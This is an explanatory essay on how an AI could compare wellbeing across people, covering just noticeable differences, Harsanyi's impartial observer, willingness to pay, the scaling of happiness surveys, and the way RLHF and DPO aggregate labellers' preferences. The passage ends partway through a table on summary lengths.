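Edgeworth suggested using the just noticeable difference, the smallest change a person can detect, as a unit that does not depend on anyone's best or worst option. Ana may be unable to tell tea with 10 grams of sugar from tea with 10.5 grams, or 10.5 from 11, but still notice the difference between 10 and 11.

Standard utility theory ignores the limits of perception, because it assumes that anyone who is indifferent between A and B and between B and C is also indifferent between A and C. If we allow for those limits, we can set the unit of Ana's scale so that she notices a difference only when it is at least 1. Doubling her numbers would then misdescribe her, because a difference of 0.6, which she does not notice, would become 1.2, which would imply that she does. In *Perception-Theoretic Foundations of Weighted Utilitarianism* (2018), Argenziano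 and Gilboa argue that data on consumers' choices are therefore enough to compare people. In an earlier version, *Weighted Utilitarianism, Edgeworth, and the Market* (2016), they derive a sum of utilities in which each person's weight is 1 divided by their just noticeable difference.

The reasoning is short for two people. Suppose Ana notices changes of at least j_Ana on her scale and Ben notices changes of at least j_Ben on his. It seems harmless to say that an option is better if one person notices a gain and nobody notices a loss. If Ana gains j_Ana and Ben loses slightly less than j_Ben, the weighted total must therefore go up, so w_Ana × j_Ana must be at least as large as w_Ben × j_Ben. Swapping their roles shows that it can't be larger either. The two products must be equal, so

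w_Ana / w_Ben = j_Ben / j_Ana

If Ana can notice differences as small as 0.01 on her zero-one scale and Ben can notice differences as small as 0.02 on his, her preferences get twice the weight of his. In the original example, her preference for x over y spans 90 noticeable steps and his preference for y over x spans 50, so the AI chooses x.

The economist Yew-Kwang Ng applies the idea to happiness by counting the smallest increments of pleasure a person can feel. Ng (1997) argues that economists went too far in replacing subjective concepts with choices, and should compare people's happiness when a problem calls for it. Counting increments of pleasure suits an AI told to maximise felt happiness better than counting every difference a person can detect. A wine taster who learns to tell hundreds of wines apart has more noticeable steps between the worst wine and the best, but may not enjoy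 the best any more than before.

Even if we count only steps in happiness, more steps need not mean more happiness. One radio's volume dial may have ten settings and another's a hundred, and the first radio may still be louder. A brain injury could leave someone able to distinguish only mild, bad and terrible pain. Terrible pain would then be only two steps worse than mild pain, but it would be wrong to conclude that it matters little.

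The rule about unnoticed losses also contains a hidden assumption about how one person's steps compare with another's. Suppose the AI makes ten changes, each of which moves Ana up one noticeable step and Ben down nine-tenths of one. Each change counts as an improvement under the rule because Ben does not notice it. By the end, Ana has gained ten steps and Ben has lost nine, which he does notice. Anyone who doubts that ten of Ana's steps are worth more than nine of Ben's should therefore doubt the rule.

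### Harsanyi's impartial observer

Harsanyi tried to build comparisons between people out of a single person's preferences. He asked us to imagine an impartial observer who has an equal chance of being anyone in society, with that person's circumstances and tastes. For *n* people, the observer's expected utility from an option *a* is

V(a) = (1/n) Σᵢ U(being person *i* if the AI chooses *a*)

The observer therefore prefers the option with the highest average utility. For a fixed group of people, this option also has the highest total. The utilities are all on the same scale because the same observer compares all the lives.

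The preferences behind *U* are extended preferences, since they rank being Ana in one situation against being Ben in another. We need such comparisons to put Ana and Ben on one scale, because we learn nothing about Ben from how an observer ranks Ana's situations alone. Suppose the observer regards being Ben with y as equal to a 60 per cent chance of being Ana with x and a 40 per cent chance of being Ana with w, and regards Ana and Ben as equally badly off with w. Then Ana's utilities stay as they are, Ben's best options are worth 0.6, and x has a higher total utility than y, 1 against 0.7.

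It is unclear what it means for Ana to prefer being Ben, because she could not be Ben and still be herself. Adler (2014), in *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons*, points out that an observer cannot take on another person's features if having them would make the observer someone else. He replaces empathy, which is imagining oneself as the other person, with sympathy, which is concern for them, so the observer asks which life to want for someone they care about.

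Greaves and Lederman (2016), in *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being*, think that extended preferences make sense without this change. They compare these preferences with beliefs about oneself. The philosopher John Perry described noticing that someone in a supermarket was spilling sugar, and only later realising, "I am making a mess". Believing this is different from believing that a man named John Perry is making a mess. In the same way, Ana can have a preference about being Ben without wanting the impossible situation in which Ana is Ben. She also doesn't need to think her preference could be satisfied, just as someone can prefer to be well while knowing that they will remain ill.

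### Do all observers agree?

If observers disagree about whose life is better, we need to know whose preferences to use. Harsanyi thought they would all agree if the description of each life included the causes of that person's preferences, such as genes and upbringing. He assumed that people with the same background would react alike.

John Broome's objection, as in the case of Paul, is that a cause of someone's preferences need not be something those preferences are about. In an example that Greaves and Lederman borrow from him, Olga values intellectual achievement more than money, and Neil values money more. Olga would rather be an academic who loves academic work than a banker who loves banking. Including the upbringing behind each taste in the description does not remove the disagreement, because Olga's upbringing has made her prefer the academic's whole life, including its tastes and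 their causes, while Neil's has made him prefer the banker's. Broome (1998) concludes in *Extended preferences* that if all information about wellbeing had to come from preferences, we could not compare wellbeing between people at all, and he takes this as a reason to reject that restriction.

Harsanyi's assumption is more plausible for feelings. Two observers who knew everything about what causes pleasure and pain might well agree about how happy Olga and Neil are. Greaves and Lederman note that some of Harsanyi's writing suggests he meant satisfaction as a feeling. But the observers would then be reporting a fact about happiness, and that fact, rather than their preferences, would make the comparison true.

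Adler accepts that sympathetic observers will disagree, and bases comparisons on many observers instead of one shared ranking. In earlier work, he proposed that one life is at least as good as another exactly when everyone's extended preferences rank it at least as high. In *Aggregating extended preferences*, Greaves and Lederman object that this makes almost no lives comparable. Under this rule, if one person in a country regards education as a curse, a life with more education is not better than an otherwise identical life with less. A single dissenter could even overturn the judgement that Queen Victoria was better off than an average Roman slave.

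They then prove that many other ways of combining extended preferences have the same fault. Suppose a method uses only people's preferences, follows them when they are unanimous, and treats people alike. Suppose also that if it ranks one life above a second and the second above a third, it ranks the first above the third, and that its ranking of any two lives depends only on how people rank those two. If people's preferences can vary enough, such a method must give everybody a veto, meaning that it cannot rank one life above another if even one person prefers the second.

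Greaves and Lederman suggest giving up the condition that a comparison of two lives depends only on how people rank those two. One method without this condition scores each life by its position in each person's ranking and adds up the scores. But if positions in a ranking are good enough, we could compare Ana and Ben by the positions of their situations in their own rankings, and would not need extended preferences. Greaves and Lederman find it more promising to look for the overall ranking that disagrees with people's individual rankings as little as possible. This could place Queen Victoria above the slave even if a few people disagreed. It would also make comparisons depend on who is in the population, so Olga's life might count as worse than Neil's in a city of bankers and better in a university town.

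### Respecting people's preferences about their own lives

Even a good way of combining extended preferences faces another difficulty. If wellbeing is the satisfaction of preferences, the life Ana prefers for herself must be better for her. Greaves and Lederman show that this requirement can conflict with other comparisons on which everyone agrees.

Suppose Ana cares most about being an artist and Ben cares most about being a banker. Both also like long holidays, though less than they like their preferred work. They compare four possible lives:

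| Life | Ana's ranking | Ben's ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Ben as an artist with long holidays | 1st | 3rd |
| Ana as an artist with short holidays | 2nd | 4th |
| Ana as a banker with long holidays | 3rd | 1st |
| Ben as a banker with short holidays | 4th | 2nd |

By her own preferences, Ana is better off as an artist than as a banker. She and Ben both rank Ana the banker above Ben the banker, because she has longer holidays. By his own preferences, Ben is better off as a banker than as an artist. Together, these judgements place Ana the artist above Ben the artist. But Ana and Ben both rank Ben the artist above Ana the artist, because as artists he has the longer holidays, so the ranking is circular.

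The circle arises because Ana thinks art would be better even if she had Ben's tastes, and Ben thinks banking would be better even if he had hers. Harsanyi ruled this out with a principle of acceptance, which requires everyone to accept each person's ranking of their own possible lives. Greaves and Lederman find no good argument that rational, well-informed people must follow it. Olga may understand banking perfectly and still think that if she had a banker's tastes, it would be better not to satisfy them. If that is rational, a theory based on extended preferences may have to override people's preferences about their own lives, which it was meant to respect.

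We could instead require that if one life is at least as good as another, every rational, well-informed person ranks it at least as high. Ana would then have to accept that banking is better for Ben, since he prefers it. But Olga and Neil might still disagree about whether her life is better than his. If both are rational and well-informed, neither life can be at least as good as the other, because either Olga or Neil ranks them the other way, so the two lives cannot be compared. Some rational, well-informed people would disagree about almost any two lives, so an AI could compare hardly any.

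To avoid this, we could say that rational, well-informed people never disagree about which life is better. At least one of Olga and Neil must then be irrational. Greaves and Lederman find it odd that what Robert would prefer if he were fully informed and rational could then depend on whether Sarah exists, even if he does not care about her, because his preferences would have to agree with hers. The account is also circular, because it says that a life is better because rational people prefer it, and that people are rational only if they prefer the better life. They compare this to saying that 1 + 1 = 2 because rational people believe it, and then defining rational people as those who believe correct sums.

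Their argument is a serious problem for anyone who wants preferences alone to determine who is better off, but less of a problem for designers who use extended preferences as evidence. If most people who have experienced both deafness and chronic pain say that pain is worse, an AI can treat their answers as evidence that it is, without assuming that the answers make it true.

### Money as a common scale

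Money looks like a simpler solution because it puts everyone's preferences in the same units. We could ask how much each person would pay for the option they prefer, then choose the option with the largest total. If people really have to pay, they also have a reason not to exaggerate.

Suppose an AI must route night flights over either Ana's neighbourhood or Ben's. Ana earns €100,000 a year and would pay €1,000 a year to avoid the noise. Ben earns €10,000 and would pay €200. Judged by willingness to pay, the planes should fly over Ben. If Ana actually pays Ben €500 a year, both are better off than if the planes flew over her, and the AI does not need to compare their utilities.

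In their New Welfare Economics, Kaldor and Hicks counted a change as an improvement if the winners *could* compensate the losers, even if they never did. If nobody pays Ben the €500, he has the noise and no compensation. Greaves and Lederman object that the test reintroduces comparisons between people, because it assumes that an extra dollar adds the same amount to everyone's wellbeing however rich they are. Some economists reply that governments should count every euro equally when judging individual projects and help poorer people through taxes and benefits. This is reasonable where those taxes and benefits exist, but an AI cannot treat Ben as compensated if nobody pays him.

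An extra euro usually matters less to people the more they have, because they meet their most urgent needs first. If utility rises with the logarithm of income, and Ana and Ben have the same capacity for happiness, an extra euro is worth ten times as much to Ben. Paying €1,000 would cost Ana 1 per cent of her income and lower her utility by about 0.01. Paying €200 would cost Ben 2 per cent of his and lower his utility by about 0.02. The noise therefore matters about twice as much to him, so the planes should fly over Ana.

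This calculation assumes that Ana and Ben have equal capacities for happiness, as Robbins would point out. But counting every euro equally requires a much less plausible assumption. With logarithmic utility, an extra euro adds *k*/*y* to a person's happiness, where *y* is their income and *k* is their capacity for happiness. Ana's income is ten times Ben's, so a euro would be worth the same to both only if her *k* were also ten times his. Robbins's visitor made the same claim about his caste, and the only evidence for it here would be that Ana is richer.

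Adjusting for income gives only a rough scale. Two people who earn €10,000 can differ greatly in what they own, whom they support and what they need to spend on their health. A student with wealthy parents may find it easy to pay €200, while someone else on the same income may have to go without medicine to pay it.

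## Whether reported happiness can serve as the common scale

Since money is an unreliable guide to how much people gain, an AI might ask them how their lives are going. Governments already do this. Britain's Office for National Statistics asks hundreds of thousands of people to rate their happiness and life satisfaction from 0 to 10, with questions such as "Overall, how satisfied are you with your life nowadays?"

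An AI could add up people's reported happiness scores. The Happier Lives Institute, a research organisation that studies how to improve wellbeing, describes a unit for this, the WELLBY, which is a gain of one point on a 0 to 10 scale for one year. If an AI raised Ana's score from 6 to 8 for a year and this lowered Ben's from 5 to 4 for the same year, the total would rise by one WELLBY.

Such sums make sense only if four conditions hold:

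- The feeling itself comes in amounts, so that one change in it can be larger than another.
- Reports are linear in the feeling, so that going from 4 to 5 is the same change as going from 8 to 9.
- Each person uses the scale in the same way over time.
- Different people use the scale in the same way.

If we can only rank feelings, we can't add them up. If reports are not linear, a one-point rise near the bottom of the scale may reflect a larger or smaller gain in happiness than a one-point rise near the top. If Ana's use of the scale changes, a higher answer may mean she has lowered her standards. But people's zero points need not match, so it doesn't matter if Ben always answers one point lower than Ana would for the same feeling.

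Life satisfaction is also a judgement about one's life, which can differ from how pleasant the life feels. Ana may be satisfied with a hard life because she values her work. Designers who want to maximise felt happiness would have to ask people how happy they feel, and the same four conditions would apply to those answers.

### Changing the distances between the answers

Bond and Lang (2014), in *The Sad Truth About Happiness Scales*, argue that we can never know more than how people's happiness ranks. They compare happiness to height in a world where nobody could agree whether to measure it in centimetres or in the logarithm of centimetres. Any rule that gives higher answers higher values would then fit the answers equally well, and some of these rules reverse comparisons between groups. Suppose we survey two towns:

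| Town | Answers | Average | Average after squaring each answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Half say 3, half say 9 | 6 | 45 |
| B | Half say 6, half say 7 | 6.5 | 42.5 |

Town B has the higher average, but if we square the answers, town A does. Squaring keeps the answers in order but makes each step near the top of the scale count for more, which helps town A because half its people gave answers there. If half of town A had said 6 and half 9, town A would have had the higher average under every rescaling that keeps the answers in order.

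Questions with only a few possible answers raise a further problem. People who give the same answer may not be equally happy, so a group whose answers look happier can be less happy on average. In one of Bond and Lang's examples, 20 per cent of group A are "very happy", 25 per cent are "pretty happy" and 55 per cent are "not too happy", compared with 15, 30 and 55 per cent of group B. If happiness follows a bell curve in each group, and we set the boundaries between the three answers at 0 and 1, average happiness is −0.18 in group A and −0.14 in group B. Group A has more very happy people but just as many unhappy ones, so its curve must be wider, which puts its unhappy members further below zero.

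Bond and Lang prove that a change of scale that keeps individuals in the same order of happiness can almost always reverse which of two groups is happier on average. Such a change exists if happiness in the two groups follows curves of the same standard shape and one curve is even slightly wider. For example, whether men have become happier relative to women since the 1970s depends on whether happiness follows a bell curve or a lopsided one.

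The objection is strongest if happiness is only a ranking. Someone who thinks, as Kahneman and colleagues do, that pleasures and pains have intensities can answer that some of these scales describe the feelings correctly and the others distort them. We then need evidence about which scales are believable.

### Evidence that the steps are roughly equal

*The scientific value of numerical measures of human feelings* (Kaiser and Oswald, 2022) used surveys that followed people in Germany, Britain and Australia for at least 20 years. People rated their satisfaction with their home, partner, job and health, and the researchers compared these ratings with whether people moved, separated, changed jobs or went into hospital in the following year.

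Less satisfied people were more likely to do each of these things, and the relationship was mostly close to a straight line. The relationship looked much the same when the researchers compared each person only with themselves in other years. In nine of twelve comparisons, a single satisfaction score predicted people's actions better than a set of facts about them taken together, including income, education and number of children, though often by a small margin.

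These results are good evidence that people do not pick their numbers at random, but weaker evidence that each step on the scale marks an equal change in feeling. A linear relationship between satisfaction scores and job changes shows that scores are linear in feeling only if the chance of leaving is too. People may instead put up with mild discontent and leave only when it becomes severe. The results also do not show that Ana's and Ben's scores share one scale, since Ben could feel everything half as strongly as Ana and leave his job at half the discontent.

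Kaiser and Lepinteur (2026), in *Measuring the Unmeasurable?*, asked British and American adults directly about the steps between the numbers on a life satisfaction scale. After answering the life satisfaction question, participants moved markers for the numbers along a line until the gaps matched how they had understood the scale. A score of 0 meant that the gaps were equal, and a score of 1 meant that a single gap took up the whole range. The 883 people who passed the checks scored 0.17 on average, after adjustments for effort and for those who said they had meant to make the gaps equal. The markers' random starting positions would have scored about 0.3. Most other methods gave scores below 0.17, including one that compared people's ratings of their own height with their actual height.

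Kaiser and Lepinteur then reproduced the results of 73 economics papers on wellbeing. About 60 per cent of the estimated effects can change direction if we allow any order-preserving change of scale, as Bond and Lang do. The share falls to about 25 per cent if we allow only changes roughly as uneven as people's actual use of the scale.

The relative sizes of effects were more fragile, which is a problem for an AI that adds up gains and losses. It has to estimate how much extra income would make up for losing a job, not just whether each makes people more or less satisfied. Kaiser and Lepinteur found that this amount can vary substantially even if people use the scale only slightly unevenly.

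### Rating the darkness of a circle

Even if the steps on Ana's happiness scale are all equal, they may not be the same size as Ben's. Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2023), in *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being*, measure such differences with calibration questions, which ask everyone to rate the same thing, such as how dark a grey circle is. If Ana says 70 and Ben says 55, the difference must come from the two of them, because they saw the same circle.

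In 2022, they surveyed Americans who did small paid tasks on Amazon's Mechanical Turk website, and analysed the answers of the 3,358 who passed quality checks. These people rated 33 aspects of their wellbeing on a slider from 0 ("Lowest level possible") to 100 ("Highest level possible"). They also answered 18 calibration questions. Nine were about pictures, such as grey circles, curved lines and regions on an invented map. In the other nine, called vignettes, people read a short description of a situation, such as having a certain ability to remember things, then imagined being in it and rated it.

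People who gave the pictures higher ratings also tended to rate their own wellbeing higher. The correlation was only 0.12, but the darkness of a circle has nothing to do with how well someone's life is going, so the most likely explanation is that some people prefer higher numbers. The correlation for vignettes was higher, at 0.39, which may be because each person uses the scale in a similar way for all questions about wellbeing, or because people filled in missing details from their own lives.

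Benjamin and colleagues describe each person's use of the scale with two numbers. Leaving out random errors, a person's rating is

r = 60 + α + β(w − 60)

Here *w* is the average rating people would give if they were all in this person's state. Benjamin and colleagues call it "common-scale" wellbeing. The shifter, α, is how far the person's ratings are above or below other people's, and the stretcher, β, is how widely they spread their ratings around 60. The shifter had a standard deviation of about 8 points, and 95 per cent of people had a stretcher between 0.4 and 1.6.

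Suppose Ana and Ben both have a common-scale wellbeing of 70, and an AI can help one of them.

| | Shifter | Stretcher | Rating now | Reported gain if helped | Gain on the common scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 8 | 1.3 | 81 | 10 | 7.7 |
| Ben | −8 | 0.7 | 59 | 8 | 11.4 |

An AI that trusted their ratings would treat Ana as much better off than Ben but still help her, because her reported gain is larger. Dividing each reported gain by that person's stretcher shows that Ben would gain more. The shifters do not affect either gain.

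Scale use varied with people's circumstances. Married people and those who often attended religious services tended to give the calibration questions higher ratings and to spread their ratings less. Unemployed people and those with higher incomes spread theirs more. But together, all the characteristics the researchers measured explained only 7 per cent of the variation in shifters and 14 per cent in stretchers. An AI could therefore learn little from Ana's age, job and religion about how she uses the scale.

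### What changes after correction

Correcting for differences in how people use the rating scale had little effect on which circumstances were associated with higher life satisfaction. Before correction, unemployed people rated their life satisfaction about 8 points lower than otherwise similar people with full-time jobs. After correction, the gap was between 7 and 9 points, depending on the method. Results for anxiety changed more. Each step up in religious attendance was associated with a 1.8-point higher rating for freedom from anxiety before correction, but about 1 point higher afterwards.

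Removing random errors and correcting for scale use cut the variance of people's life satisfaction by more than half, but only about a fifth of such falls came from correcting for scale use.

To test the method, Benjamin and colleagues had people rate their own height on the slider and also give it in feet and inches. A perfect match would have produced a coefficient of 1. The coefficient was 0.49 before correction and 0.85 after, although part of the improvement comes from removing random errors. The result is encouraging, but we can't check the correction for happiness in the same way because happiness has no equivalent of feet and inches.

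The correction depends on four assumptions:

- Each person's ratings are a straight-line function of everyone else's.
- Everyone perceives the calibration questions in the same way.
- People use the scale for their wellbeing as they do, on average, for the calibration questions.
- Errors in people's answers are unrelated to one another, to their stretchers and to their wellbeing.

Straight lines fit the data well. The assumption about perception is plausible for pictures, though screen brightness varies. It is less plausible that people use the scale the same way for their own lives as for circles. In a follow-up survey with 388 calibration questions, people's general habits accounted for only about three-fifths of the differences in scale use, and the rest depended on the topic.

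Life satisfaction scores are also hard to compare because people may care about different parts of their lives. An artist and a banker might rank the same lives differently, and shifting or stretching one person's scale could not correct for that.

The method also works better for groups than for individuals. Even with 18 calibration questions, the estimate of a person's stretcher is so imprecise that dividing by it could give wildly wrong results. Benjamin and colleagues therefore correct averages and relationships across many people. An AI that spoke to Ana every day could ask her many more questions, but the way she uses the scale might change over time. When people answered the same calibration questions again, typically seven weeks later, 89 per cent of the variation in stretchers had persisted, but only 55 per cent of the variation in shifters.

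Commenting on the study, Kaiser (2026) said that the modest effect on estimates such as the unemployment gap would be good news for researchers if it held more widely. Kaiser asked whether the results would hold in other cultures and in traditional surveys, and suggested varying the set of calibration questions. Unchanged results would support the assumption that everyone perceives the questions alike.

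The Unjournal, which publishes evaluations of research, treats the 2023 paper as an interim version and lists a forthcoming revision with data from the Understanding America Study, a large representative sample. One of its evaluators, Alberto Prati, doubted whether the correction would work well with only two or three calibration questions, which is as many as most surveys could include.

### Vignettes and the zero point

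An older method uses only vignettes, in which researchers describe an imaginary person's life and ask everyone to rate it. If Ana rates the life at 6 and Ben rates it at 4, the researchers treat her 6 and his 4 as equivalent. According to the Happier Lives Institute, such studies generally find that people's answers are not perfectly comparable, but that the errors are usually too small to change the direction of an effect.

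A vignette about life satisfaction should reveal more about how someone rates their own life than a grey circle does. But it leaves more for the reader to imagine. Ben may assume that the person has a family and savings like his own, or he may be unable to imagine a life very different from his. Circles avoid these problems but miss any rating habits that are specific to life satisfaction. The methods can go wrong for different reasons, so agreement between them would be reassuring, but researchers have done little to check whether they agree.

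The Happier Lives Institute tried several methods in a pilot survey of 128 people in Britain. The sample was too small to estimate how comparable their answers were, but it gave tentative evidence that people use the scale roughly linearly. The pilot also asked about the zero point, which matters if an AI can lengthen lives. On average, people said they would be neither satisfied nor dissatisfied at 5.3, but indifferent between being alive and being dead at 1.3.

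Suppose an AI can either raise 100 people's satisfaction from 6 to 8 for a year or give 100 people at 6 an extra year of life. The first option is worth 200 WELLBYs. The second is worth 70 if the zero point is 5.3 and 470 if it is 1.3, so the AI's choice depends on which zero point its designers use.

### Scales that move

People may redefine the scale as their lives change. Suppose Ana's reported life satisfaction falls from 7 to 5 when she injures her knee, and returns to 7 two years later, although her knee is no better. She may have adapted and become more satisfied. Or she may be no more satisfied than when she answered 5, but now call this a 7 because she compares herself with other people who have bad knees. Benjamin and colleagues note that researchers have usually interpreted such recoveries as real changes in wellbeing.

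People's memories provide a partial check. If Ana gives the same answer two years running but says her life has improved, her scale may have moved. The Happier Lives Institute cites several studies that found inconsistencies between how people rate their present wellbeing, how much they think it has improved and how they remember the past. Moving scales might also help explain the Easterlin paradox, in which richer people report higher wellbeing than poorer people, but people's reported wellbeing does not seem to rise as their country grows richer over the long term. If standards rise with incomes, a 7 today may describe a more satisfied person than a 7 did fifty years ago.

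But the inconsistencies could also come from faulty memories, like those of the colonoscopy patients. Calibration questions do not depend on memory. If Ana rates the same circle higher this year than last year, she probably now uses higher numbers in general. Even if she rates it the same, she may have changed her idea of a satisfying life.

### Ana's 7 and Ben's 5

Suppose Ana reports a life satisfaction of 7 and Ben reports 5. An AI could use Benjamin and colleagues' estimates to compare their wellbeing roughly, if it treated the answers as 70 and 50 on the study's slider and assumed that wellbeing and errors follow bell curves. On average, someone with Ana's answer is only about 8 points better off on the common scale than someone with Ben's, because much of the 20-point gap comes from random errors and differences in how people use the response scale. The chance that Ana is better off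 than Ben is about two in three.

The AI could improve on this by asking the same people again on other days and adding calibration questions. It could be far more confident about the averages of two large groups, because random errors would nearly cancel out, although any difference in how the groups use the scale would remain.

Even a perfect correction for scale use would not show that two people's feelings are equally intense. Suppose that on a shared scale of felt happiness, Ana's feelings range from 0 to 100 and Ben's from 0 to 50. Each uses "lowest level possible" for the bottom of their own range and "highest level possible" for the top, so when Ana's happiness is 70 and Ben's is 35, both report 70. They give the grey circle the same rating because they see equally well and use numbers in the same way. They also give the vignettes the same ratings, because Ben imagines how he would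 feel in each situation and places it at the same point in his range as Ana does in hers. Since all their calibration answers match, a correction based on those answers would leave both reports at 70.

Ben would break the assumption that people use the scale for wellbeing as they do for calibration questions, since he doubles his ratings of his feelings but not of circles, and no calibration question could reveal this. If people generally treat the ends of the scale as their own worst and best, adding up their answers is a form of zero-one normalisation, which treats everyone's full range as equal. Benjamin and colleagues avoid calling common-scale wellbeing "true" wellbeing, and say that economists need further assumptions before they can use it as utility.

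A defender of happiness surveys can reply that people want others to understand their answers, so they try to use the scale as they expect others to. They would then take 10 to mean the happiest that anyone ever gets, and Ben would give himself a 3 or a 4. The economist Thomas Schelling argued that people can often coordinate in this way without communicating. For example, two friends who lose each other in a shop may both go to the main entrance. But both friends can see the entrance, whereas Ben has never felt Ana's happiness. He has to judge how happy people can be from their faces, words and circumstances, which might be the same in someone who felt twice as much.

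The AI could still assume that equal corrected scores mean equal happiness, as List suggests for facial expressions and brain activity. The assumption doesn't have to be exactly right for the AI to choose correctly. If the AI can raise either Ana's corrected score by 10 points or Ben's by 15, it should help Ben unless each of Ana's points represents more than 1.5 times as much happiness as each of Ben's.

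## What AI training on pooled human feedback adds up

Developers of language models show people, called labellers, two answers to the same question and ask which is better. They seldom ask them to rate their happiness from 0 to 10, so utility here means satisfied preference. The main method of training on these choices, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), turns them into a single score for each answer and then trains the model to give answers with high scores. Labellers often disagree, so each score combines the preferences of many people. The method gives each labeller's preferences some weight, though developers rarely say how much.

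### From choices to a reward

RLHF has two stages. In the first, developers build a reward model, a program that gives every answer a score called its reward. They usually rely on the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that the chance of choosing answer *x* over answer *y* depends on the gap between their rewards:

P(x over y) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(x) − r(y))))

If the rewards are equal, the chance is 50 per cent. A gap of 1 raises it to 73 per cent, a gap of 2 to 88 per cent and a gap of 5 to 99 per cent. Developers look for the rewards that make the labellers' actual choices most probable.

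In the second stage, they train the language model to give answers with high rewards, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) gives the formula for the ideal result, which depends on the size of the gaps between rewards. If the penalty has a strength of 1 and *x* has a reward 2 points higher than *y*, training makes *x* about 7.4 times as likely relative to *y* as it was before. If the gap is 1 point, training makes *x* only about 2.7 times as likely. A related method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), trains the language model on the choices without a separate reward model, but makes the same assumption about how people choose.

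### When consistency counts as strength

Labellers may be tired, reading in a second language, or unsure which of two long answers is correct. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, include this in their formula for how one person chooses:

P(x over y) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(u(x) − u(y))/τ))

Here *u* is the person's utility and τ is the amount of noise in their choices. The paper sets τ to 1 for everyone "for simplicity". Suppose Ana and Ben both prefer *x* to *y*, and the true utility gap is the same for both.

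| | True gap | Noise | How often they choose x | Gap inferred if noise is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2 | 1 | 88% | 2 |
| Ben | 2 | 2 | 73% | 1 |

Under the Bradley–Terry model, Ben's less consistent choices count as a weaker preference, which has the same effect as halving his weight. Collecting more choices between the same answers would not correct the mistake, because a gap of 2 with a noise of 2 predicts the same choices as a gap of 1 with a noise of 1.

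The mistake can change which answer gets the higher reward. Suppose Ana prefers detailed answers by 2 and Ben prefers brief ones by 3, so brief answers have the higher total utility. If Ana's choices have a noise of 1 and Ben's have a noise of 2, Ana chooses the detailed answer 88 per cent of the time and Ben chooses it 18 per cent of the time. If they label equally often, the detailed answer is chosen in 53 per cent of comparisons and gets the higher reward.

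Setting everyone's noise to 1 in effect weights each person by 1 divided by their noise. Argenziano and Gilboa's rule for just noticeable differences similarly gives more weight to people who can detect smaller differences. But they argued for their rule, whereas the weights here follow from a simplification.

People can make two choices equally consistently even when one matters much more than the other. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, compare an answer that fixes an obvious spelling mistake with one that corrects dangerous medical advice. Nearly everyone would choose the improved answer in both cases, so the Bradley–Terry model would assign both improvements about the same value. They add that a typical dataset contains only one choice between any two answers, so developers can't observe how consistently a person would choose between them. The reward model has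 to estimate this from other people's choices and from similar answers.

Developers could identify careless labellers by including some pairs with an obvious right answer, and then adjust for carelessness. They would still not know whether a careful labeller who always makes the same choice cares a lot or just finds the choice easy.

### What anonymous choices leave out

Developers usually pool the choices without keeping track of who made them. Even if everyone's noise really is 1, this loses information that they need to work out average utility. Consider two groups of labellers choosing between *x* and *y*:

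| Group | Preferences | How often x wins | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild agreement | Everyone prefers x by 0.2 | 55% | x is higher by 0.2 |
| Strong minority | Three-quarters prefer x by 1, one-quarter prefer y by 5 | 55% | y is higher by 0.5 |

Both groups produce the same data, however many choices developers collect, so any method that uses only those data must treat the groups alike. The minority's strong preference has little effect because the Bradley–Terry curve flattens out. Someone who prefers *y* by 5 already chooses it 99 per cent of the time, so a stronger preference would barely change their choices.

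Shirali and colleagues prove that with at least two answers and two types of people, anonymous choices cannot show which answer has the higher average utility. The proof covers the Bradley–Terry model and any other model in which the chance of choosing an answer changes smoothly with the gap in utility between the answers.

Knowing which choices came from the same person helps. If each labeller made the same choice twice, without remembering the first time, people in the group with mild agreement would repeat their choice only about 50 per cent of the time, compared with about 70 per cent in the group with a strong minority. Shirali and colleagues use pairs of choices by the same person to estimate how much preferences vary, and adjust DPO accordingly. In a simulation with three types of user, ordinary DPO favoured a compromise answer, while the adjusted version favoured the answers with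 the highest average utility.

If developers can get a choice from every type of person on every pair of answers, they can recover the average exactly by looking only at unanimous choices. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the odds of everyone choosing *x* rather than everyone choosing *y* are *e* raised to the sum of everyone's gaps. For example, four people from the group with the strong minority might include three who prefer *x* by 1 and one who prefers *y* by 5. Their gaps sum to −2, so they will unanimously choose *y* about seven times as often as *x*. The unanimous choices correctly identify *y* as the better answer, although *x* wins most individual choices.

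However, those four people would agree only about 2 per cent of the time, and this method discards all other choices. Shirali and colleagues prove that, with more than three types of people, a method of this kind that trains the language model directly must discard every disagreement if it is to find the best result reliably. They tested the method on a language model with three types of simulated user, who preferred long, short and medium-length conversations. Reward models trained on anonymous choices agreed with the true average in 89.6 per cent of test cases, and those trained on unanimous choices in 93.9 per cent. For DPO, training on unanimous choices raised agreement from 67.4 to 71.7 per cent.

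Unanimous choices still do not solve the problem of noise. If the person who prefers *y* by 5 has a noise level of 2, that gap counts as only 2.5, and the sum favours *x*.

Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, prove that anonymous RLHF gives each person the same utility on average as they would get from an AI that picks a labeller at random for each question and chooses as that person would. Such an AI follows that labeller's preference however much is at stake for everyone else. The result assumes that people's utilities depend in a simple, additive way on features of the answers, and that users ask the same kinds of questions that appeared in training.

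The same paper shows that labellers can move the model closer to what they want by exaggerating, which means choosing more consistently than their preferences warrant. Ben could therefore regain some of his lost influence by always choosing brief answers, but Ana could exaggerate too, by always choosing detailed ones.

### Why training follows the Borda count

Given many choices from people who disagree, RLHF and DPO rank answers by Borda count, which is the chance that a randomly chosen person prefers an answer to a random alternative from those on offer. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell first showed this in 2023.

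Developers choose the rewards that best fit the feedback, which makes each answer's predicted share of wins equal to its actual share. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a higher reward always means a higher predicted share of wins against the same set of alternatives. So the answer that wins most often gets the highest reward, even if another answer would give people more utility on average.

Shirali and colleagues illustrate the difference with summaries of three lengths and three equally large groups of users. The bottom row gives the share of comparisons each length wins against the other two, if developers compare all three equally often.

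| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users who prefer long summaries | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Users who prefer short summaries | 4 | 1 | 0 |
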